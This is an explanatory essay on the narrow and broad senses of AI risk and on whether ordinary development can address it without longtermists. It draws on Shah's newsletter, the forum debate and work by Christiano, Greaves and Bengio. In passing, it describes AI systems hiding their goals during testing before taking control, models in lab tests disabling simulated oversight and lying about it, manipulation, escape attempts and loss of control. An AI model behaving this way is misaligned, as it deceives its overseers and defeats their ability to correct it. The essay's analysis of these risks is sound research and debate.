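# Narrow and Broad Senses of AI Risk, and Whether It Can Be Addressed Without Longtermist Priorities

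## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do lasting damage to humanity's prospects. The phrase has two senses. Narrow AI risk is the risk of a technical accident in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Broad AI risk is the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in any way, including through misuse, bad collective choices or philosophical error. Longtermism is the view that the far future is a moral priority, and people who hold it did or paid for a good deal of the early work on AI risk. Researchers disagree about whether the world needs longtermism, or more effort from longtermists, to get through the development of AI safely.

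The disagreement became explicit in early 2020, when Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published issue 80 of his Alignment Newsletter, titled "Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists". The issue summarised conversations with four optimistic researchers, including Shah himself. He estimated a chance of around 90% that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe even if longtermists did nothing further about it. In the comments, a reader named Wei Dai asked which AI risk the optimists meant, and he later suggested that the title should have begun "Why some forms of AI risk".

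Shah was optimistic about ordinary development, meaning what AI companies, researchers and regulators would do about safety without additional effort by longtermists. The word "additional" matters because longtermists were already at work in 2020, and Shah was not estimating how things would have gone if they had never existed.

### Two questions under one title

The title raises the factual question of whether people with ordinary motives, such as staying alive, selling a product that works and keeping out of court, would make AI safe. It also raises the ethical question of whether the reasons for reducing the risk depend on the value of the far future.

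Suppose an engineer expects companies to fix dangerous AI because nobody will buy a system that acts against its owner. She also thinks her own children's lives are reason enough to want it fixed. She answers yes to the factual question and no to the ethical one. Her brother expects companies to fix only the problems that hurt sales. The remaining problems worry him only because of what people born centuries from now would lose. He gives the opposite answer to each question.

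The answer to one question doesn't settle the other, though the two are easily confused. Further work can be worthwhile even if ordinary development will probably cope with AI risk. Paul Christiano, another of the four researchers, estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, which Shah called a relatively optimistic number. Christiano still considered the work very valuable, because he thought a concerted effort by longtermists could reduce the loss to 5%. A motive that everyone shares can also produce too little action. For example, everyone in a town may want a flood wall for selfish reasons while each household waits for the others to pay.

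### The terms

**Alignment** is the technical problem of building an AI system that tries to do what its operators want. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano called such a system "intent aligned" and a system that isn't trying to do what we want misaligned. His usual example of misalignment is an AI that wants the world to contain many paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish. The definition concerns the system's aims, not its skill. A travel assistant that books the wrong airport because it misread a message is aligned but bad at its job. One that invents a booking number to earn a good rating is misaligned, however capable it is.

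Some authors use "aligned" more broadly. According to Shah, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, once defined an aligned AI as one that produces good outcomes when run. This is a much stricter standard than trying to do what its operators want, since a system could try its best to do that and still produce a terrible outcome because they wanted something terrible.

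An **existential catastrophe** is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. The usual reference is Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which counts a risk as existential if it threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to drastically and permanently reduce what that life could become. Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. Humanity might also survive but never reach technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. It might reach maturity in a form that is irreparably bad, or reach a good form of it and then ruin its prospects.

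Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two plainer cases. In one, advanced technology allows an oppressive regime to take permanent control of the whole world, and most future people live badly under it. In the other, a nuclear war leaves survivors at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. Neither is extinction, but Greaves holds that analysts worry at least as much about such outcomes.

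Human extinction could also occur without an existential catastrophe. If our descendants evolved so far that biologists put them in a different species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but Greaves does not find that alone alarming. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the disappearance of a biological species from the destruction of humanity's future potential. It still classes human extinction as existential in the scenarios it assesses, because it explicitly assumes that extinction there would also end the prospects that matter.

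An existential catastrophe differs from an ordinary disaster in that nobody can undo it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses this permanence to distinguish the most extreme losses of control over AI from those that people could eventually reverse. But permanence is hard to verify. Greaves imagines an observer shortly after a worldwide takeover with the help of AI. The regime looks likely to last forever, but the observer cannot know that it will. If an existential catastrophe is defined by what is actually lost, the observer therefore cannot know whether one has taken place. People who want to prevent such catastrophes have to work with probabilities.

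The difference between extinction and the wider concept affects the answer to the factual question. Extinction would kill executives, regulators and customers, so they have a selfish reason to prevent it. A permanent loss of potential might leave many living people comfortable. Dai pointed this out to Shah, who agreed that, other things being equal, a risk affecting only future people seemed more likely to come about because people would care less about it.

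Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe **longtermism** as roughly the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. They contrast it with familiar appeals to think ahead about climate change or poverty, which look forward by decades or perhaps a century. Under longtermism, what we should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. In the debate over AI, a longtermist is someone who chooses their work based on that view.

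Whether someone is a longtermist depends on their reasons for supporting an activity, not on the activity itself. A health minister who pays for a disease-surveillance laboratory because a pandemic could strike within ten years need not be a longtermist, but a donor who pays for the same laboratory because an extinction-level pandemic would prevent all later generations from existing is one.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) goes further and argues that what matters most about anything we do now is how it affects the far future. The far future here means everything after some surprisingly distant date, say, a hundred years from now. A person can accept longtermism but reject this stronger view, treating the far future as one priority among several.

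**Expected value** is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a project has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected value is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 lives. Christiano's 10% is an expected loss of the future's value, so it does not mean a 10% chance that everyone dies. It could come from a 10% chance of losing all of that value or a 20% chance of losing half.

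Arguments about the far future lean heavily on such sums, and the one that Greaves and MacAskill offer for AI is short enough to follow in full:

1. They assume a chance of at least 0.1% that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction, or worse, over the coming century.
2. They estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1% of those catastrophes. The reduction in risk is then 0.1% × 1%, or 0.001%.
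3. Divided over the billion dollars, each $100 buys a reduction of one in a trillion.
4. Their most restricted estimate of the future, in which humanity stays on Earth for about a million years, contains 10¹⁴ lives. One trillionth of that is 100 lives for each $100.

For comparison, they use malaria bednets, which by their figures save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. If the future contains 10²⁴ lives, which is their main estimate, $100 spent on reducing AI risk would be as valuable as saving a trillion lives.

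The second step is a guess, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide it. But the calculation helps clarify the ethical question. If we replace the 10¹⁴ with the roughly eight billion people now alive and assume that the catastrophe would kill them all, $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what bednets achieve. If we also raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 5%, which is within the 1–10% range that Greaves and MacAskill attribute to expert judgment, $100 saves 0.4 lives, sixteen times as many as bednets, without counting any future generations. So how much the case for reducing AI risk relies on the far future depends partly on how large one thinks the risk is.

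AI might become far more capable than people through **gradual or discontinuous progress**. Progress is gradual if it passes through many intermediate systems, such as ones that can do an hour's work unaided, then a day's, then a month's, with time to use and study each generation. It is discontinuous if it jumps suddenly to far stronger systems, as it would if a laboratory started a training run with systems that can draft an email and ended it with one that can outthink the laboratory's whole staff.

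Gradual progress can still be fast. Shah avoids the phrase "slow takeoff" because some people take it to mean an absence of jumps and others a climb lasting centuries. The test he had in mind counts progress as discontinuous if economic output doubles within one year before a four-year doubling is complete. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so even gradual progress, by this test, could involve growth faster than any living person has seen.

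Much of the newsletter's optimism depends on this distinction, because intermediate systems give people the chance to see a failure while it is still small. Shah thought gradual progress much more likely. He had given a 70% chance of doom if progress is discontinuous, though he was far less certain of that number than of his others. It is consistent with his overall 90% chance of safety only if he thought the chance of discontinuous progress was less than about one in seven. A reader who puts that chance at 50% could accept everything else Shah says and still be much more worried than he is.

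### The people in the debate

Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems in universities and companies, and most of them do not work on catastrophic risks. AI safety and governance specialists are a much smaller group. Safety researchers try to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Greaves and MacAskill list Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, MIRI, and teams inside Google DeepMind and OpenAI as groups doing this work. Governance specialists work on policy, especially cooperation between countries and between companies, at places such as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

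MIRI, a small organisation, plays a large part in the argument because it speaks for the pessimists. Shah, summarising his fellow optimist Christiano, says that MIRI and machine-learning researchers disagree mainly about what trial and error can achieve. The researchers expect to try many things until something works, whereas MIRI expects the problem to be so hard that trial and error will produce solutions that only appear to work.

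Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, from evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many longtermists belong to it, but many other members give to global health or animal welfare instead. Much of the early money for AI safety came through the movement. Greaves and MacAskill report that in 2020 the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation with close ties to the movement, was the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, and that it spent under $30 million a year on them. Ideas about AI risk also spread through the movement. One speaker, whose talk at Google had appeared on MIRI's blog, reposted it to a forum for effective altruists to introduce AI risk as a cause that deserved their attention. Shah also cross-posted his newsletter to the forum.

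These groups overlap, which makes the factual question hard to test. A longtermist on a company's safety team is doing longtermist work and is also part of the company's own safety effort. If the company's systems turn out safe, optimists and sceptics can still disagree about whether to credit the company's motives or the longtermists it happened to hire.

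## Where does technical alignment end and wider AI risk begin?

The boundary depends on how much one asks of an aligned system. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, asks only that it try to do what its operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant doing their best. An assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the employer likes them is still aligned. Learning more about the employer would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

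Christiano treats moral mistakes the same way. An aligned AI can be wrong about ethics, and correcting its mistakes is part of alignment only insofar as this helps the AI try to do what its operator wants. On this view, alignment is the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing, which is separate from working out what the right thing is.

Christiano admits that a broader definition is defensible. He prefers the narrow one because the broader one includes problems he thinks are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. He has also given a talk on how the pieces of alignment relate to the broader project of making AI go well, so he sees alignment as only part of that project.

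### What each definition leaves out

Christiano's definition leaves out competence. It also puts no condition on what the operator wants, so an assistant that is perfectly loyal to a tyrant counts as aligned with the tyrant.

It also leaves out later generations of AI. Christiano lists building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one among the mistakes an aligned AI might make. Suppose a company asks an aligned model to design its successor. The model tries its best but makes a mistake, and the successor pursues goals that nobody chose. This is the kind of technical accident that narrow AI risk refers to, even though the first model was aligned throughout. Aligning one generation of systems therefore does not remove narrow AI risk.

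Reducing narrow AI risk does not always require alignment. Christiano used to describe his subject as part of "the control problem", a phrase he took from Bostrom. The problem is how to cope with the possibility that an AI has different preferences from its operator. Alignment is one way to cope, by preventing the difference from arising, but a laboratory could also lock the AI in a very secure box. If the box held, there would be no accident even though the system was misaligned.

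Christiano calls his own definition extremely imprecise. It is hard to say what a machine-learning system is trying to do, even when we know the objective it was trained on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but most people are not trying to have as many descendants as they can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that illustrates the same problem. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Christiano thinks "what the operator wants" is even more troublesome than "trying".

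Under MIRI's wider definition, an AI is aligned if running it produces good outcomes, whatever its motives. The tyrant's assistant and a well-meaning AI that makes a disastrous moral mistake both fail this test. MIRI also wants any AI that builds successors to build them well, whereas Christiano is content to leave the next generation of AI systems in at least as good a position as ours, since they will be better informed and more intelligent than we are. Shah suggests that MIRI's broader ambition is one reason it is more pessimistic, though probably not the main one.

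But the wider definition doesn't distinguish between causes of failure. A bad outcome can come from an AI's bad motives, a fact it lacks or a malicious owner, and these problems need very different remedies. Read literally, the definition is also too lenient. Christiano would call an AI misaligned if it constantly looked for a way out of a secure environment, but under the wider definition it would count as aligned as long as it did useful work and failed to escape.

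Policy work has a third usage. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Whether an AI that helps its user rob a bank counts as misaligned then depends on whose intentions the writer means.

### The argument over the phrase "AI risk"

In the comments on the newsletter, Wei Dai asked Shah what machine-learning researchers would do after an AI deliberately caused a problem that it knew its makers did not want. Shah thought that strong enough warning signs of this kind would stop people from building artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) until they had solved safety. By "solved" he meant that the AI would not be trying to deceive us or work against us, which is less than Dai's usual standard, under which people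 must also solve philosophical problems.

Dai concluded from this that if people will probably reach Shah's standard anyway, longtermists should work on the problems beyond it. Shah agreed. Dai then asked him to make clear that he was optimistic about only some kinds of AI risk.

Shah rejected that description of his views, saying he was optimistic about all the safety problems people had proposed, including the philosophical ones. He also defended his use of "AI risk". AI Impacts, the research group behind the interviews, had looked for people sceptical of "AI risk", and all four interviewees in the newsletter had argued against the risk of a technical accident in which an AI works against its makers. Shah took this as strong evidence that people now understand the phrase in the narrow sense, whatever it originally meant.

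The interviews were weaker evidence than Shah thought, partly because he was one of the four people interviewed. Dai replied that the interviewers might have signalled which risk interested them, or that the four might simply have talked about what they worked on. People can discuss their own specialty without thinking that "AI risk" refers only to it. Dai had also been using the term broadly for some time without anyone objecting.

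Dai pointed out to Shah that they already had two clear phrases, "technical accidental AI risk" and "AI-caused x-risk" (existential risk), and disagreed only about which one plain "AI risk" should abbreviate. Shah answered that about five people reading the comments had two clear phrases, while everyone else used a confusing mix of terms. He preferred following common usage to announcing a definition and pushing people to adopt it.

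Matthew Barnett, another commenter, teased Shah about this because Shah had stopped saying "slow takeoff" and was promoting "continuous takeoff" instead. Shah said that "slow takeoff" had no settled meaning, whereas most listeners understood "AI risk" in the narrow sense. He was also writing for a much wider audience than the people who read every post on the forum.

Barnett nevertheless wanted to keep the term "AI risk" narrow. He feared that if its meaning broadened, nobody would know what anyone else meant by it, and it would become a buzzword, as he thought "the Singularity" had. Journalists would attach Terminator scenarios to it and could claim that researchers used it to mean many different things. Outsiders might conclude that every project to reduce "AI risk" was equally worthwhile. Machine-learning researchers would start to distrust safety researchers for sharing a vocabulary with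 people worried about the Terminator.

Dai replied that the earliest considered use of "AI risk" he could find was in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis*, which defined it as "the risk of AI-caused extinction". That definition covers any route by which AI causes extinction. Dai thought it reasonable to widen "extinction" to existential catastrophe, as people had since done. On this account, the broad sense came first and Barnett was proposing a change.

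Dai also argued that nobody can draw the narrow boundary cleanly. He gave the example of updateless decision theory, which proposes that an agent follow the policy it would have chosen before learning its particular circumstances. He saw no reason to force a choice between calling this a technical advance and calling it a philosophical one. In another example, an AI persuades people with wrong but convincing moral arguments, and they then order their AIs to do terrible things. This falls somewhere between accident and misuse, because the cause is partly a defect in the AI and partly human nature. Even purely deliberate harms might have technical solutions.

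Dai said that using "AI risk" to mean only technical accidents was like using "apple" to mean only red apples. Barnett replied that he would not want "biorisk" to expand to include the loss of biodiversity, ordinary terrorism (because humans are biological) or zombie uprisings. Dai answered that the "bio" in "biorisk" stands for bioweapons, not biology in general. Barnett accepted this but said he hadn't known it, so the word was evidently easy to misuse.

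Barnett wrote that Dai had mostly convinced him, chiefly with the historical argument, but he kept some reservations. He thought academic philosophers had spent too long on whether machines could be conscious or deserved rights, and that this had done the field more harm than good. He also thought that calling a problem "technical" made people hold back from strong opinions until they knew something about it, and that calling it "accidental" made it less polarising.

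Dai asked Barnett whether he had seen the confusion he feared. Barnett said that most people outside effective altruism and the forum, and even some inside, assume that AI risk isn't technical and isn't about accidents. This supports his worry but weakens Shah's case, because Shah had appealed to what listeners understand and wanted to reach a wide audience. If Barnett was right, most of that audience took "AI risk" to mean something other than what Shah meant.

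Whoever is right about the phrase, the interviewees argued mainly about technical accidents, so their arguments are primarily evidence about that danger. Shah's optimism about other dangers needed separate support.

### Classifications of the wider risks

Outside the forum, people commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, define accident risks as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risks as harms from people who use AI unethically, most clearly those with malicious motives. They argue that both ideas draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, and that a third, structural perspective is needed to see the earlier steps.

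A structural perspective looks at how technology changes people's incentives, and at how existing incentives change what people do with technology. One prominent account of the First World War holds that European railways contributed to it because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and all at once, or not at all. Historians still debate this, but if it is true, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

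AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. A state is safer from attack if it can strike back, and it relies on hidden submarines and missiles to do so. If AI helped a rival find them, even a state that wanted only to defend itself would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis. Any resulting war might not involve AI weapons.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by asking what would have prevented the harm. In the misuse perspective, it could have been prevented by changing a malicious person's motives or access, and in the accident perspective, by a more careful or competent engineer. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations, changing any one person's behavior would leave the danger much the same.

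They treat structural risks as overlapping with other kinds of risk, and use an Uber crash to show that an accident can have structural causes. In early 2018, one of the company's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

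*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a co-author, builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe and likewise says that dividing risks into accident and misuse misses a great deal. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader placed catastrophes that people cause unintentionally, through negligence, between the two categories. The dispute was partly about blame. If "accident" means that nobody was at fault, a company that ignored a known danger hasn't had one. Shah disagreed that people use the word this way for products, since they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural", rather than "accident", suggested that nobody in particular had done wrong.

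In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) sorts catastrophes by how they unfold. Under the decisive hypothesis, AI that surpasses human intelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She finds this assumption in the work of Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk, who wrote that he understood catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

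In her illustration, set in 2040, fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise in biology use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage.

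This thought experiment gives no evidence of how likely such a collapse is. Some of its ingredients might also be enough on their own, since a bad enough pathogen would be a decisive event by itself. But Kasirzadeh does show why it is a mistake to separate existential risks from "social" ones such as misinformation and job loss merely because each social harm is limited, since these harms could add up to a collapse. Geoffrey Hinton made that separation in 2023, when he said that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's present harms, because hers were not "existentially serious".

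Bengio and colleagues wrote for governments, and they use three categories:

- Malicious use covers crime and AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can only at extreme cost.
- Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society. They cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy, the ability to form one's own judgements and act on them.

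The categories include fraud and unemployment, which would not normally end humanity's prospects, so they are not a list of existential risks. They are also not a complete list of harms, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included. They also warn that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

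Loss of control is hard to classify as a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody could build or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe that humans should have less of it. The AI would then be working as intended. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control fades. They treat the active kind as a malfunction and discuss scenarios similar to the passive kind partly under the heading of human autonomy.

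### Four cases

Consider a country whose government, companies and army all use advanced AI, and four ways in which things might go permanently wrong there:

- **Deception.** A model hides its real goals from its makers during testing and later takes control.
- **Seizure.** A general uses a fully obedient model to take power for good.
- **Persuasion.** An AI offers its users a bad moral argument, which convinces them, and they order something terrible.
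- **Slow loss.** People hand over one decision after another to systems that each do as they are told, until humans have no real influence left.

The table applies each definition and classification to the four cases. It assumes that every case ends in an existential catastrophe.

| | Deception | Seizure | Persuasion | Slow loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment failure for Christiano? | Yes | No | No, if the AI was sincerely trying to help | No, if each system tries to do what its operator wants |
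| Alignment failure on MIRI's wider definition? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since no single system produces the outcome |
| Narrow AI risk? | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| Broad AI risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | Misuse | Between accident and misuse | Structure |
| Kasirzadeh | Decisive, if the takeover is sudden | Closest to decisive, if sudden | Depends on what the people order | Accumulative only if it ends in a collapse |
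| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction: loss of control | Malicious use | No clear place | Systemic: passive loss of control |

Only deception counts under every definition of alignment and under both senses of AI risk. People may slip so easily from one sense to the other partly because deception is the example they have in mind for both. Even deception can be hard to classify in practice. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it. One could call that disobedience, or an overly literal reading of a reckless instruction.

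Alignment and safety differ most sharply when someone uses AI to seize power. Better alignment in Christiano's sense would give a general planning a coup a more reliable model, and a coup needs reliable helpers. Such a seizure belongs under malicious use in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although the sections there cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons, not a takeover of government.

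Whether persuasion counts as misalignment depends on what the AI was trying to do. If it was sincerely trying to help its users think, it made a moral error of the sort Christiano allows an aligned system to make. If it chose an argument because it would work on them, it was manipulating them, and most people would call that misaligned. The transcript might look the same in both cases. An AI can also influence people without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which the opinions of people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards those the chatbot suggested. They discuss this study under human autonomy, but put manipulation under malicious use. An AI that misleads people by honest mistake has no obvious place in either category.

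A society's gradual loss of influence over events is the hardest case to classify. It isn't abrupt, so it isn't decisive in Kasirzadeh's sense. But her accumulative hypothesis requires a trigger and a collapse, and a society could lose its influence without collapsing. This is also the case least likely to show up in tests of individual systems, because every system might pass.

### Comparing two estimates

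Two people can hold identical beliefs about these cases and give very different figures for "AI risk". Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 4% from deception, 3% from seizure, 1% from persuasion and 4% from slow loss, and assumes that at most one of them will happen. If she defines "AI risk" narrowly, as deception only, she answers 4%. A colleague with the same beliefs who defines it broadly, to include all four, answers 12% and could seem three times as worried. Comparing two estimates therefore requires knowing which outcomes each one covers, and whether it counts only extinction or every existential catastrophe. The same problem arises with surveys of researchers.

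The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh lists four uses: an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. The last two are both numbers, and people confuse them. If slow loss would destroy half of the future's value and the other cases would destroy all of it, the forecaster's expected loss is 4 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 10%, but her probability of catastrophe is still 12%.

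Shah's 90% is a probability and Christiano's 10% is a share of expected value, so it is a coincidence that they add up to 100%.

Christiano argued that few things can each cut the future's expected value by 10%, because a hundred of them would leave almost nothing (0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 1/38,000). When a commenter on the newsletter questioned this, the reply was that we should compare fragile worlds, which face a hundred such threats, with robust worlds, which face none. Even if both are equally likely, nearly all the expected value lies in the robust ones.

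That may be a good reason to plan as if our world were robust, but it is not evidence that our world is robust. One commenter compared it to falling from a 90-storey building, where most of your expected utility lies in the possibility of a net below, but you will almost certainly die. Richard Ngo asked that summaries of Christiano's interviews make clear that Christiano was weighting possible worlds by their value. Rafael Harth objected to calling the results probabilities. A reader who takes "10%" to mean a one-in-ten chance of disaster may therefore misunderstand both what the number measures and how Christiano weighted it.

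The estimates also depend on different conditions. If the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives this century, and that all four catastrophes require it, her 12% estimate rises to 15% if such AI does arrive. Shah's figure excludes additional effort by longtermists. Christiano's more hopeful figure of 5% includes it, so anyone who quotes only that number is already counting the longtermist work under debate.

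Estimates for different categories of risk can be added together only if the categories don't overlap. A catastrophe that came about as the Uber crash did would count as both an accident and a structural risk, so adding the estimates for those two categories would count it twice.

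## Why do some researchers expect ordinary development to handle the risk?

Much of the case for optimism comes from five interviews. In 2019 AI Impacts asked Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson how dangerous they thought advanced AI would be. Bergal and her colleagues had looked for prominent researchers, inside and outside AI safety, who were relatively optimistic that people would develop advanced AI safely (Bergal 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*).

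AI Impacts chose the five for their optimism, so the interviews can help explain why a well-informed person might be optimistic, but not how many well-informed people are. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because nobody who expected disaster was included. Shah told his interviewers that he was optimistic compared with other alignment researchers but possibly pessimistic compared with the general public.

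The interviews bear on whether ordinary development will make AI safe, but not on why anyone should care, because the interviewers deliberately left ethics aside. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, a transcript from August 2019, Shah began by mentioning that people will care much less about AI safety if they reject longtermism or the total view of population ethics, which values an outcome by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Robert Long, one of the interviewers, answered that they were mainly looking for factual disagreements, and the conversation moved on.

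Bergal reports that all five seemed to expect progress without a sudden jump, but she does not quote Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Rohin Shah's newsletter also covers only the other four.

### Robin Hanson and Adam Gleave

Hanson, an economist, takes what forecasters call the outside view, judging AI by the record of other technologies instead of the details of how it works. Progress in most fields comes in many small steps, so he expected the same of AI and thought human-level systems might be centuries away. The AI boom of the 2010s looked to him like earlier booms, which had produced little.

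Hanson thinks intelligence is a large collection of tools, most of them useful for only a few jobs, and that people will have to find them one by one. A sudden leap in AI ability would be possible if intelligence were instead one simple thing that someone could discover. Hanson adds that humans seem to owe their success to learning from one another, not to a small change in the brain that made them generally smarter.

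By 2019 many researchers had stopped focusing on a sudden leap in AI capabilities. They argued instead that AI would be dangerous for the same reason that employees are hard to manage. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who has separate interests and may know more. A landlord who lives abroad might lose some rent to a manager who pads the repair bills, but he still owns the building. Hanson interprets the economic research as showing that such losses are limited even when the agent is smarter than the principal.

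Shah found this hard to believe of perfectly rational agents, and wrote that he and others had searched for papers on the subject but found few. Courts and land registries also protect the landlord. It is uncertain whether anything similar would restrain an AI much smarter than the people who run the courts.

Hanson still wanted perhaps a hundred people to keep an eye on the danger, and everyone else to wait for a concrete design, when effort would achieve more. He also worried that AI safety's thousands of fans would predict doom more confidently than the researchers did, and that the public would stop listening when doom failed to arrive. Shah agreed with almost all of this, though he noted that it was more or less an argument against his doing AI safety research at all.

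Hanson's timetable of centuries now looks too long. In November 2026 Christiano cited a set of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours each. AI systems could do about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Progress that fast can still come in small steps, so Hanson's doubts about a sudden leap have held up better than his timetable.

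Gleave, an AI safety researcher, doubted that an AI starting with no resources or legal protection could fight all of humanity. A sudden jump in ability might make this possible, but he saw little reason to expect one, because AI was advancing through more computing power rather than fundamental insights. He saw about a 10% chance that safety is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests, with only designs based on mathematical principles being safe. He also expected researchers to have much better tools by the time the problem became urgent.

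But Gleave was critical of the AI researchers he expected to solve the problem. He thought they had become almost obsessed with flashy results and paid little attention to reliability. Even aeronautical engineers, who take safety very seriously, have accidents with new designs. AI researchers lacked that focus, and he doubted they would develop it without commercial or outside pressure. He believed they would get to the safety problems eventually, but not as far ahead of time as he would like.

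Gleave's case for safety work did not depend on predicting catastrophe. He argued that some organisations were trying very hard to build artificial general intelligence, that success would transform the world, and that the field was not doing the engineering that makes systems dependable. He said he would worry more if he saw an arms race or good evidence for "inner optimisers", which are goal-seeking processes that arise inside a system during training and may pursue something its makers never intended.

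### Paul Christiano

Christiano starts from the fact that developers will be trying to build AI that does what they want, so anyone who predicts doom has to explain why developers would fail. He considers two explanations. The first is that nobody can tell a well-meaning AI from a hostile one in advance, because the hostile one will behave well until it is strong enough not to. Researchers call that change a treacherous turn. The second is that "doing the right thing" is too vague for developers to select systems by.

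He finds both arguments plausible but sees many points at which they could fail. There might be no problem, a modest effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. He calls these "saving throws", after the dice rolls that let a player in a role-playing game escape harm, and any one of them would be enough. If there were three independent saving throws, each with an even chance of working, all three would fail only one time in eight. But they may not be independent. A company that ignores a safety problem is also unlikely to sign an agreement about it, and the more the saving throws tend to fail together, the higher the risk.

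Christiano thinks that people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, so he considers early failures to solve alignment only weak evidence that it can't be solved. He thinks even a proof of impossibility would help, because nobody wants to build an AI that will turn on its makers, and a proof might persuade everyone to stop. Shah replied that alignment might take longer because it isn't a clean problem: nobody can state it without intuitive notions such as "trying".

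Christiano also believed in 2019 that people cared little about AI risk because the arguments for it were not yet very compelling. If he was right, better arguments would bring more action. MIRI considers the existing arguments compelling already, so it has reason to be pessimistic, since people who ignore a good argument today may also ignore it later.

### Rohin Shah

Shah is optimistic mainly because he expects AI systems to fail in small ways before they fail in ways that kill everyone, and he expects developers to learn from the small failures. He gave the example of fairness, where a great deal of research followed after someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports his claim that researchers respond to problems, but it doesn't show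 that they solve them before release, as they would need to do with a lethal problem. Others expect developers to patch the symptom and carry on, and Shah did not know why his intuition differed from theirs.

Shah reasoned about deception in the same way. He could hardly imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, since people who noticed what it was doing would switch it off. But he would expect cruder deception to appear earlier, in systems too weak to do much damage, and someone would then investigate why the system had hidden information. The one exception he allowed was that people might gradually hand the economy over to AI systems that run it better, until people have little say in it. This would require no deception, and he said it still seemed entirely possible.

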